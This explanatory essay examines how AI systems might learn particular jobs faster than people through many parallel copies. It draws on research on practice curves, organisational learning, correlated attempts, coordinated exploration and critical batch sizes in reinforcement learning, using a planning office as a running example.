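# How AI systems could learn particular jobs faster than people, through parallel practice and faster trial and error

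## What learning a job involves, and where a machine could save time

An AI system has learned a job when it does the job's tasks about as well and as fast as an experienced worker. People need weeks, months or years of practice to reach that level, even with the right qualifications. AI systems might need less time because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once and pool what they learn. Each copy may also try, fail and correct its mistakes more quickly than a person can. These advantages help much more in some jobs than in others, because running more copies doesn't shorten the wait for a result. A programmer can find out within seconds whether code passes its tests, while a personnel manager may wait a year to find out whether she hired the right person.

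### What a trained newcomer still lacks

Job-specific skill is the competence that comes from practice in one occupation, firm or role, beyond general ability and textbook knowledge. A newly qualified town planner starting work in an English city's planning office, for example, knows the law, can read a site drawing and has studied the city's development plan. She does not yet know how much detail the highways engineers want before they will answer a query, or which neighbourhoods oppose every tall building. Her colleagues could write this down for her, though in most offices nobody does. Other parts of the job can't be written down. An experienced planner can sense that the committee will refuse a scheme some time before she can say why.

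That last kind of know-how, which shows in practice and is hard to put into words, is called tacit knowledge. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay on the blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones takes the idea from Michael Polanyi, who contrasted it with explicit knowledge, which people can write down as text or even as axioms. Hugh-Jones finds some tacit knowledge in even the most formal subjects, such as the tricks mathematicians use, and far more in skilled physical work and in dealing with people, as in negotiation and sales. He thinks text conveys a little of it, since anyone who reads an internet forum for long enough gets a feel for its culture, but he doubts that it conveys much. He also asks whether a planner's tacit skill in Leeds would be useful in Bristol, and for reasons like this he expects that AI will have to master occupations one at a time.

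Developers train language models on more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so a model has already learned much of the explicit part of a new job before it starts. The remaining question is how long it takes to learn the rest.

### How long people take

A study by the bank Mellon Financial found that new clerical workers took an average of eight weeks to become fully productive, professionals 20 weeks and executives more than 26 weeks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly*.

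Economists have estimated what this delay costs employers. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (2018) puts the average cost of filling a skilled vacancy in Switzerland at about 16 weeks' wages. The search for a candidate accounts for 21 percent of that, the newcomer's low initial output and formal instruction for 53 percent, and the disruption to colleagues who help them learn the job for 26 percent. A Swiss firm therefore spends about twelve or thirteen weeks' pay on bringing a skilled hire up to speed. In *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024) used employer surveys to estimate total hiring costs at about a quarter of a year's salary in Switzerland and a third in Germany, again with a large share going to the newcomer's adaptation.

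In those surveys, each firm reports how many days a new hire is less productive than an average skilled worker. To convert a German firm's answer into money, Aepli and colleagues assume that productivity rises at a constant rate. In their illustration, a recruit starts at 60 percent of a colleague's output, gains ten percentage points a month and catches up after four months. The average shortfall over that period is 20 percent, so the firm loses a little less than one month of work.

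These figures are managers' estimates of how long recruits take to match the average skilled colleague, which is well below mastery. The recruits had also learned the occupation before they arrived. Apprentices in Germany and Switzerland, who start from nothing, train for two to four years and learn most of their firm's own practices along with the trade. An AI system would start somewhere between an apprentice and a skilled recruit, because it has a graduate's book learning but none of the practical experience that the recruit brings from her last job. The weeks in the Mellon study are therefore too short a benchmark for it, and the years of an apprenticeship are probably too long.

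### The practice curve

Psychologists have measured the course of practice more exactly, on smaller tasks. Their best-known result, the power law of practice, relates the time a task takes to the number of times a person has done it:

time per task = a × N^(−b)

Here, a is the time the first task takes, N is the number of tasks done so far, and b sets how steeply the time falls. With b = 0.32, ten times the practice roughly halves the time. If a planner's first routine report takes her 100 minutes, her tenth takes 48, her hundredth 23, her thousandth 11 and her ten-thousandth about five. She needs nine more reports to save the first 52 minutes, but nine thousand more to save the last six.

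Whether practice really follows this curve is in dispute. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, trace the history. In 1981 the cognitive scientists Newell and Rosenbloom took 15 experiments, averaged the participants in each, and found that a power curve fitted better than an exponential one every time. Later theories of learning took the power law as given. Then in 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort went back to the individual participants in 17 data sets, fitted a curve to each person and condition separately, and found that in most cases the exponential did better:

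time per task = c + d × e^(−rN)

In this formula, c is the best time the person will ever reach, d is the gain that practice can bring, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Each repetition achieves the same fraction r of the remaining improvement. With r = 0.01, for instance, 69 repetitions halve the remaining improvement and the next 69 halve it again. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks as N grows, so improvement slows more and more but continues for much longer.

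Averaging explains how the two findings can both be true. Everyone improves at the start of an experiment, but later only the slow learners are still getting faster. This gives the group's average curve a long tail that need not appear in any one person's curve.

Evans and colleagues reanalysed the 17 data sets with a method that penalises formulas flexible enough to fit almost anything. An exponential form did best in 15, and a power curve modified to allow a slow start did best in the other two, both from mental arithmetic. The plain power law did best in none. In 13 of the 17, the best formula was one in which learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The power law also gave odd predictions for the start and end of practice. For one participant practising a sequence of key presses, it implied a first try of 15.9 seconds and an eventual time of 0.11 seconds, while the exponential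 gave a more believable 6.3 and 1.71 seconds.

The evidence favours an exponential curve for a single task that someone repeats in a laboratory. A job is a bundle of many tasks, some of which people learn in days and others over years. Because averaging exponential curves with different rates can produce something close to a power curve, the job as a whole could follow one even if every task within it followed an exponential. The difference matters for a machine that can practise far more than a person, because on an exponential curve a thousand more repetitions of a task already near its floor bring almost no improvement. Extra practice then helps only if it brings new kinds of case. The experiments also timed correct answers to short problems, so they are little guide to how people acquire judgement, which is most of what the planner has to learn.

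Practice at work is also less smooth than either formula implies. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that performance can stall when a person has exhausted one method and improve rapidly again when she finds a better one. In experiments Rickard published in 2004, 71 percent of the practice series contained a sharp transition of this kind. These jumps matter for parallel practice because one learner could in principle find the better method and all the others could start using it the same day.

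### How far organisations share what they learn

Firms have tried to spread lessons this way for as long as they have had more than one site, and economists have measured how well it works. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners. As the stores gained experience, their unit production costs fell significantly. Experience in one store also helped other stores with the same owner, but not stores with different owners. The stores also quickly lost the knowledge they had gained.

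The same issue arises within a single plant when a second shift starts work. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996) studied a factory that went from one shift to two. They examined how much of the first shift's knowledge carried over when the second began, how much passed between the shifts once both were running, and whether the knowledge lasted. These questions apply just as well to copies of a model.

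Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, found that workers at a car assembly plant did not retain most of what the plant learned, even though the learning came about largely through them. They connect this with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. On that reading, if a worker finds that a part jams when she fits it from the left, she reports the fault, the plant changes the procedure, and whoever works at that station next year benefits without having met the problem.

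An AI system could take this much further. All copies of a model start with the same weights, the stored numbers that hold what the model has learned. A developer who improves those weights can give every copy the improvement by copying a file. The pizza stores had nothing comparable. But the developer must first combine the separate lessons of a thousand copies into one set of weights, and human organisations offer little guidance on how to do that.

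### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit acts on the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them until the network produces useful behaviour.

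In the first phase, the training program gives the network a stretch of text and compares its guess at the next word with the word that actually follows. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right word more likely, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. A developer repeats this training step an enormous number of times, usually on many stretches of text at once.

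Prediction of this kind teaches a model what people have written. To go beyond that, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. Wyclif's Dust gives the example of completing "2 + 2 =". Both methods reward "4", next-word training because many people have written it there and reinforcement learning because it is correct. The difference matters when nobody has written the answer down, as with a request to remove the arrowheads from one particular diagram.

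Reinforcement learning is the nearest thing a model has to practice on the job. An attempt is one try at a task from start to finish. In each round, copies of the model make their attempts, and training then uses the results to change the model's weights before the next round. The method works only when a person or program can score the result, and tasks of this kind are much rarer than text and cost more to produce.

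A model's weights normally stay fixed after its public release, so a user who tells the model that it did a good job does not change them. Transformer gives several reasons for this. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, a loss so abrupt that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still see it in large language models, although developers can reduce it by mixing old material in with the new. Malicious users could also easily corrupt a model that adjusted itself to every comment. According to the computer scientist Yejin Choi, the safety tests that a model passed before release may also no longer be valid if it keeps learning afterward.

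A model with fixed weights can still use new information temporarily. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, any documents the user has supplied and the work so far. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and two million tokens are about 25 novels. Suppose a planning office uses a model to draft its letters, and someone tells it that the highways engineers always want a traffic count. The model can apply that rule for the rest of the session. After the session ends, the model no longer has the rule unless the software saves it separately and puts it back into the window next time.

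### The time-to-competence formula

For a person and a machine alike, the length of time it takes to learn a job comes down to how many rounds of practice the learner needs and how long each one lasts:

time to competence = number of rounds × (time to act + time for feedback + time to update the learner)

The planner's time to act is the hours she spends on a case. Her time for feedback is the wait for the committee's vote or, if the developer appeals a refusal, the months until an inspector rules. Her time to update is however long she needs to reflect in order to do better next time, often no more than an evening. A model may draft its recommendation in minutes, but it must then wait for the same committee and, if there is an appeal, the same inspector before a training step changes its weights.

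Parallel copies can reduce the number of rounds, because each round contains more attempts, but they don't shorten each round. Faster computers shorten the time spent acting and updating. The wait for feedback depends on the job, and shrinks only if somebody finds a faster substitute for the real result. If the planner's model needed ten rounds and each result took six months, learning would take five years, however many copies the office ran.

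Checking that incoming applications are complete is a simpler piece of the planning office's work. Suppose the checker finds out at once whether she was right, and that it takes 10,000 applications to become good at this. A person who checks 20 a day needs 500 working days, or about two years. A thousand copies of a model, each working at the same pace, reach a combined 10,000 in half a day, after ten applications each.

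The half-day figure is based on the assumption that 10,000 tasks done at the same time teach as much as 10,000 done in sequence. For the person, each application is a separate round of trial and error. She brings to her 5,000th what the first 4,999 have taught her, and she can make mistakes that would never occur to a novice. The copies all start with the same weights. If training changes those weights only after the half day is over, all 10,000 attempts are a beginner's attempts, and together they amount to a single round.

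At the other extreme, a learner might have to absorb the lesson of each application before it could learn anything from the next. Running more copies would then save no time. At 24 minutes an application, 10,000 rounds of one application each take 4,000 hours, which is the person's 500 eight-hour working days, or 167 days for a machine that runs around the clock. In practice, the time copies save depends on how few rounds are needed. If 100 rounds of 100 applications each were enough, 100 copies would finish in 40 hours, plus the time for 100 updates.

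## How much experience parallel copies collect

The thousand copies in the planning office are few for a large AI company, which may serve hundreds of millions of people. If copies pool what they learn, together they soon gain more experience than one person could in a lifetime. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this gives machines a decisive advantage over brains.

Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines. Thousands of identical copies can each look at different data, work out how their weights should change and then all adopt the average change. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a later interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he adds that copies with a trillion connections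 would exchange something like a trillion bits each time they shared their changes. What a brain has learned, by contrast, depends on that particular brain and dies with it. Hinton (2023) points out that the same would be true of a computer that exploited the quirks of its own hardware to save energy. A younger machine could acquire that computer's knowledge only by imitating its outputs, a process Hinton calls slow and painful.

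Developers already train models on text in roughly this way, with many machines processing different portions at once. Practice at a job is harder to divide up because the copies must first produce the experience. The argument also holds only if their experiences differ.

### Two routes to a million copies

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt quantified Hinton's argument, forecasting that a language model in 2030 could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day. A million copies working at human speed for a day would collect a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down. Most of his effort went into showing, in two ways, that a company could run a million copies.

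Both ways require converting human thinking speed into model output. Steinhardt took 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought. At 1.33 tokens a word, that is about 500 tokens a minute, so a copy that generates tokens at that rate counts as one person thinking.

The first route starts from the computers a company needs for training. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took as much computation as generating about 900 billion tokens with the finished model. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need 3,400 years to produce that many. Steinhardt expected a leading model of 2030 to use about 33,000 times as much training computation as GPT-3, but it would also be larger and need more computation for each token. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing computation between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, the best size grows with the square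 root of the computation. The number of tokens the model could generate with its training computation would therefore also grow by the square root of 33,000, or about 180 times. GPT-3 was four times as large as the rule recommends for its training computation, so a model of the recommended size gains another factor of four, for a total of about 2.5 million years. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million, mainly because developers might run short of good text, and gave even odds that the figure would lie between 400,000 and 10 million.

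The company still has those computers when training ends. If the training run lasted 1.2 years, the same machines could do 1.8 million years of thinking in the next 1.2 years, which is the work of 1.5 million copies running side by side. Steinhardt treated this as a minimum, since the company could buy more machines. It could also run fewer copies at a higher speed, though this would somewhat reduce total output.

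The second way to estimate how many copies could run at once is from the number of users. If a million people are using a model at the same moment, its owner must have enough machines to run a million copies. In January 2023 ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day. Steinhardt assumed that each of them asked for a few minutes' worth of text, which added up to about 50,000 days of thinking every day. Reaching a million would take twenty times as much use, or roughly 250 million daily users. He thought this quite plausible, since Facebook had two billion.

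Neither route shows that a model would learn as much from a million days of experience as a person would. Steinhardt based that conclusion on a separate claim, that training on very large batches wastes little of the experience the copies collect.

### The forecast against the figures for 2026

Companies have already passed the second route's target. A million copies at human speed generate 500 million tokens a minute. OpenAI's *DevDay 2025* (2025) reports that the company's API, which lets other firms' software use its models, handled 6 billion a minute, twelve times as many. Google's *Q4 earnings call* reports more than 10 billion a minute for the same kind of service, up from 7 billion the previous quarter.

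The totals for all of Google's products are larger still. In its *Q3 earnings call*, Google reported a rise from 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 to over 1.3 quadrillion that autumn. By May 2026 the total had passed 3.2 quadrillion a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 74 billion tokens a minute, equivalent to nearly 150 million people thinking at Steinhardt's rate.

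These comparisons somewhat overstate the models' experience. Companies report tokens "processed", which presumably includes text the models read as well as text they write, and they combine the traffic of many large and small models. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals measure computing effort more than real use. But the margin is wide. If only one in twenty of the 10 billion tokens a minute that Google handles for outside software were newly generated, those alone would equal the output of a million copies.

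The number of users has probably passed Steinhardt's threshold too. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and the software vendor Panto gives a second-hand figure of over 900 million for 2026. Steinhardt's threshold was 250 million daily users, which ChatGPT would reach if just under a third of its weekly users opened it on a given day. The first route can't be checked against these figures because it depends on the training computation of 2030.

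By the same conversion, Google's traffic in May 2026 would equal about 400,000 years of human experience a day, 160 times what Steinhardt expected for 2030. This figure does not measure learning, because a model learns nothing from the traffic unless its developer later trains it on that traffic. Even then, a model may learn much less from a year's worth of generated text than a person learns from a year on the job.

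### What a human-equivalent year measures

Steinhardt's estimate is conservative in one respect, because it counts years of thinking around the clock. A million days contain 24 million hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so his estimate equals about 12,000 working years a day.

The figure for human thinking speed is much less certain. Steinhardt's source for the 380 words a minute found that people think in clipped phrases, and that the rate would be about 4,200 words a minute if those phrases were expanded into full sentences. Language models mostly write full sentences, and at the higher rate a million copies would do only as much thinking as about 90,000 people. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen, and he acknowledged that a wordy model gets less done per word than a person does.

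A bigger difficulty is that counting words doesn't measure how many attempts the copies make at a job. The person in the earlier example took 24 minutes to check a planning application. A million copies working day and night at the same pace would check 60 million a day, about one for every inhabitant of England. No planning system produces that many applications, so the copies would soon be rechecking the same ones.

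A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection in the discussion of Steinhardt's forecast. People who are learning look for what they don't know, pursue topics in depth, connect things they had learned separately, and decide when to try something new and when to rely on what already works. A model that learns from feedback on its answers does none of this, because it only responds to what people ask. People also tend to ask a model for things they expect it to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. The commenter granted that a model could learn a great deal from so much feedback, but doubted that human years were a useful measure of that learning.

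This could happen in the planning office. Officers would give the model routine letters and keep the contested schemes for themselves. After a million letters, the model would write them very well but would never have handled a contested scheme. Its human colleague, by contrast, has a manager who gives her a harder case once she has mastered the easy ones.

The objection is strongest against learning from ordinary use, because a developer who sets the tasks can include difficult ones. But a model also has to explore within a task, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews studies in which language models explored too little when they had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. In open-ended settings they did worse than people. They improved when researchers gave them an explicit method for exploring, so developers may be able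 to fix this weakness. In the paper's own experiments, where several models worked together, the failures compounded.

### Redundant attempts

A developer learns little more from two copies that make the same mistake on the same kind of case than from one. A statistical formula for a closely related problem shows how quickly such redundancy can reduce how much the developer learns from a large number of attempts.

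Suppose the planning office wants to know what share of the model's reports the committee accepts. If the reports succeed or fail independently, the variance of the average (the expected squared error of the estimate) is σ²/n, where n is the number of reports and σ² is the variance of a single result. The results won't be fully independent, however, because every copy has the same weights and every report goes to the same committee. Let ρ be the correlation between any two results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the average is then larger, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) sets out:

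variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

To find how many independent reports would give an equally precise estimate, one sets this equal to σ² divided by the unknown number. The answer is the effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.001, a thousand reports carry as much information as 500 independent ones. Adding another 999,000 reports only doubles that, to about 1,000. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 1,000, however many reports the copies write.

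The formula is exact only for estimating an average. Learning a job involves much more than that, so the formula is only an illustration here. It can underestimate how much the copies learn. If one application in 100,000 contains a forged signature, a million applications will contain ten on average, whatever the correlation, and the copies can learn from those ten. It can also overestimate how much they learn. If no copy ever telephones the applicant, no number of attempts will reveal that a call would have solved the problem.

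The correlation of 0.001 is an assumption, and researchers have measured much higher values where models judge the same item. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), each model rated every item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between a model's ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. For the most repetitive model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. Larger models' ratings were no less correlated than those of small models.

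Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not have raised that number above about 2.6. Copies at work would usually face different cases, so their results should be far less alike than in these tests, though every copy would still have the same blind spots.

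Communication can make the problem worse. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small language model answer questions, see one another's answers and revise their own. On difficult mathematical word problems, 30 debating copies produced only as much variety as about 1.8 independent answers, compared with about six when each copy could look back only at its own earlier answer. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies produced no more variety than one. Mixing models from different developers was the only remedy that worked in these tests. If copies adopt each other's conclusions too early, they stop producing the varied experience that makes running many of them useful.

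### Giving copies different things to try

A developer can reduce redundancy by having the copies try different possibilities. Researchers study this in concurrent reinforcement learning, where many agents (programs that choose actions) explore the same unknown environment at once and share their data. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) identify three requirements: the agents must use each other's results as they arrive, stick to a plan long enough to find out whether it works, and divide the possibilities among themselves.

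A common method for a single agent is to choose whichever option could plausibly turn out best, given the data so far. This fails badly with many agents that share data, because they all make the same calculation and choose the same option. If each agent instead draws a new random guess about the environment at every step, their choices differ, but each agent keeps switching plans. In one of Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's simulations, agents start in the middle of a long chain with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other, and aren't told which is which. Agents that redraw their guess at every step wander back and forth and may never reach either end.

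In seed sampling, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, each agent draws a random number at the start and keeps it. The agent combines this seed with all the agents' data to form its own guess about the environment, and acts as if the guess were true. On the chain, about half the agents set off in each direction and keep going. As soon as one reaches an end, the shared data shows where the reward is, and the agents heading the wrong way turn around.

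In another simulation, each agent commits to one of ten paths and learns the path's reward only at the end. With seed sampling, 100 agents had the same average regret (the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally) as 100,000 agents that all used the optimistic method. The researchers designed this problem to expose the lack of diversity, so the thousandfold difference is an extreme case. In a more complex search for the best ten-step route through a random network, total regret was 50 percent higher for the optimistic agents than with seed sampling, and 191 percent higher for the agents that kept redrawing their guesses.

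The first version of the method worked only in environments small enough to list every situation. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extended it to neural networks. All agents store their experience in one shared memory, but each adds its own fixed random amounts to the recorded rewards before learning from them. Two agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same record, which leads them to try different things. As evidence accumulates, the random amounts matter less and the agents come to agree. In the debates that Bertalanič and Fortuna studied, by contrast, copies shared their answers rather than their observations, and quickly converged.

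In the planning office, one copy might start from the idea that the highways engineers want a traffic count, while another starts from the idea that they ignore long letters. Each would act on its idea for a whole case, and all the copies would see the engineers' replies. Language models already vary their answers because they choose words partly at random, but this doesn't ensure that every promising idea gets tried.

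Sharing data in this way also has theoretical support. For a related method, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* that the upper limit on each agent's regret falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so with 100 times as many agents the limit is one-tenth as high.

These results apply to agents with a common goal in a common environment. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that seed sampling assumes every agent faces an identical environment, but real workplaces differ from one another. If engineers in Leeds want a traffic count and engineers in Bristol don't, a copy in Leeds can mislead other copies by sharing an accurate observation. The copies would have to learn which lessons apply only where they were learned.

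Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to language-model agents. *DPEPO* (2026) describes an agent trained to act in several copies of an environment at the same time. To find a candle, it searched three shelves at once, each in a different copy. It tried many actions in parallel at first, then focused on a few once it had a basic understanding of its surroundings.

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), the programming agent Claude Code practised a robot task, making toast, and wrote a program that was tested in 32 new scenes. A single agent took 13.7 hours, and its program scored 63.3 percent. Four agents that shared a workspace but practised in separate environments took 4.9 hours and scored 92.2 percent, although they made fewer practice attempts in total. Two copies of Codex, a rival agent, matched the score of one but took 9.2 hours instead of 14.2. Because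 these results come from just one task, luck may account for part of Claude Code's improvement with four agents.

Trying more solutions in parallel helps only if someone can recognise the best one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested this on machine-learning engineering by running three copies of an agent in parallel for 24 hours. The best of their solutions, picked with hindsight, was better than the result without parallel runs, but the solution the agents chose to submit was not. A planning office whose AI copies write a report in a hundred different ways has the same problem of recognising the best version until the committee votes.

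## How far parallel practice can replace practice in sequence

Once the committee has voted on a hundred versions of a report, the planning office's model can learn from all hundred votes together before the next round begins. In the earlier example of checking applications, learning took half a day or 167 days, depending on the number of rounds. Machine-learning researchers have a formula for the number of rounds, and they have tested it on tasks from video games to competition mathematics.

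### Averaging out the noise

Training turns each attempt into a suggested change to the model's weights, but a single suggestion is unreliable. If the committee refuses a good report because a member misread the map, training will push the model away from whatever the report did well. The right change is the average of the suggestions from every case the model could face. Nobody can calculate that average, so developers estimate it by averaging the suggestions from one round of attempts, which cancels out most of the chance errors.

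McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this averaging is worth. Let g² be the squared size of the right change, v the variance of one attempt's suggestion, and B the batch size, which is the number of attempts in the round. If the attempts are independent, the variance of their average is v/B. The developer then shifts the weights in the direction of that average by a step of size s. In the simplest case, where performance curves equally in every direction with curvature h, the expected improvement is

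gain = s × g² − ½ × h × s² × (g² + v/B)

The first term is what the step would achieve if the right direction stayed the same all the way. The second is the loss from overshooting, since the direction becomes less accurate the further the weights move, and noise adds movement that serves no purpose. With a noisy estimate, the developer therefore has to take a smaller step. The best choice of s gives

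best gain = (g²/2h) / (1 + (v/g²)/B)

Here g²/2h is the maximum gain from one round, achieved with a perfect estimate. The ratio v/g², which McCandlish and colleagues call the gradient noise scale, compares the noise in one attempt with the size of the right change. When B is far below this ratio, doubling the attempts almost doubles the gain. When B equals the ratio, the round achieves half the maximum gain. When B is far above the ratio, two separate batches would give nearly the same estimate, so a second batch adds almost nothing.

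Since each round achieves only a fraction of the maximum, the model needs correspondingly more rounds:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

S is the number of rounds, and S_min is the number needed if each round had unlimited attempts. B_crit is the critical batch size, roughly the noise scale averaged over the whole of training. Multiplying the rounds by the attempts in each gives the total number of attempts, E:

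E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

The minimum number of attempts (E_min) equals the minimum number of rounds (S_min) times the critical batch size (B_crit). A developer who trains at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of both rounds and attempts.

Suppose learning to check applications takes at least a million attempts and the critical batch size is 1,000, so S_min is also 1,000. In the table, each copy makes one 24-minute attempt per round, and getting results and making updates take no time.

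| Copies, each making one attempt per round | Rounds | Total attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 183 days |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 33 days |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million | 17 days |

A single copy would need 46 years. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves five months and takes less than twice as many attempts. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 saves about 16 more days and takes 50 times as many attempts. Practice takes at least 1,000 rounds, however many copies there are.

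The formula assumes independent attempts, so extra copies stop helping sooner when they share blind spots. McCandlish and colleagues also call its assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, but they kept the formula because it fitted their experiments well.

### Measured critical batch sizes

In those experiments, McCandlish and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly with different batch sizes, choosing the best step size for each. They counted the updates and examples it needed to reach a given level of performance. On most tasks the results followed the curve closely, but the critical batch size varied enormously. Averaged over a training run, it was about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits and 15,000 for ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs. It ranged from 400 to 8,000 frames for seven Atari games, and was about 3 million frames for one-against-one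 matches in Dota 2, a complex battle game. The researchers lacked the resources to measure it for the full game of five against five, but they put it above 8 million, the batch size OpenAI's Dota team was already using.

These figures count frames, and one attempt at a game contains thousands of them. If a Dota match had 10,000 frames, a batch of 3 million would be only 300 matches. It is uncertain how these figures translate into attempts at a job, because a planning case also consists of many small decisions that lead to a single outcome.

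McCandlish and colleagues expect harder tasks to have larger critical batch sizes because their examples have less in common. Rare rewards and long delays before a result should also add noise. This would favour parallel practice in difficult jobs, and one of their comparisons supports the idea. The noise scale was roughly a thousand times as large for Dota as for Atari, but the number of updates needed to train a player increased by a much smaller factor, so most of the extra experience Dota required could be collected in parallel. They tentatively suggest that much of the extra computation needed for more powerful models could also be done in parallel.

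The critical batch size also grows as the learner improves, typically by a factor of ten or more. In one-against-one Dota it was about 50,000 frames at the start of training, a sixtieth of the average for the whole run. A beginner makes mistakes so often that they show up in a few attempts. Later, the right change to the weights is small and can be distinguished from noise only by averaging over many attempts. In the planning office, ten letters might be enough to show that the model always leaves out the site address, but it could take thousands to show that it is slightly too lenient about parking.

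Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google tested the same relationship on a larger scale in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2019). They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, training method and data set. In every combination, as the batch size grew, the number of updates needed at first fell in proportion, then more slowly, and finally stopped falling. They found no evidence that large batches necessarily produce worse models.

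They disagree with McCandlish and colleagues about what sets the limit. The choice of data usually mattered less than the choice of network and training method. Some networks could use much larger batches than others, and a common training method that carries momentum over from earlier updates could use much larger batches than training without momentum. If this is also true of practice at a job, developers can raise the critical batch size by designing better learners, and they cannot predict it from the job alone. But the 35 combinations all involved learning from existing examples, whereas a model practising a job produces its own.

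### Tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 studied batch size in reinforcement learning for language models, the kind of training closest to practice on the job. Li, Wang and colleagues (*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, August 2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights on 4,853 mathematics problems. In each round the model answered each problem in a set eight times, and training favoured the answers that scored better than the others for that problem. They then counted the rounds the model needed to score 77 percent on two years of a national mathematics competition.

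| Problems per round | Attempts per round | Rounds to target | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 |

Between 64 and 1,024 problems per round, the model learned about as much from each attempt whatever the batch size. Over most of that range, doubling the batch halved the number of rounds. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems, the model needed 1.6 times as many attempts. These counts are approximate because the researchers tested the model only at intervals, and they don't show the smooth rise that the formula predicts. The total number of attempts nearly doubled from the smallest batch to the largest, so the critical batch size was probably in the tens of thousands of attempts.

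To get this saving, Li and colleagues had to increase the step size with the square root of the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the model, so each step can be longer. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems, the model needed 60 rounds with this adjustment and 100 without it.

Eight attempts at each of 128 problems produced a similar learning curve to 16 attempts at each of 64, so over this narrow range learning depended on the total number of attempts. With a different training method, a different model and one attempt per problem, the limit came at a smaller batch size. Batches of 256 to 2,048 attempts worked equally well, but learning was slower at 4,096.

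In October, *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examined a more common arrangement, in which the developer splits each round's attempts into several portions and updates the weights after each. The researchers trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, made eight updates per round, and used the same square-root rule for the step size. Here larger batches did require more attempts in total. To reach 15 percent accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, the model needed 1.4 times as many attempts with 4,096 per round as with 512. That ratio rose to 1.7 when the researchers used a larger step size for all batches, and to 2.3 when they doubled the step size again.

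They attribute this to overshooting. Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of attempts, and under the square-root rule each update moves the weights further. The total movement stays the same, but longer steps lose more of their value where the right direction keeps changing. The critical batch size they calculated fell from about 9,300 attempts to 4,000 and then 1,900 as the step size rose, so it depends on the developer's settings as well as the task.

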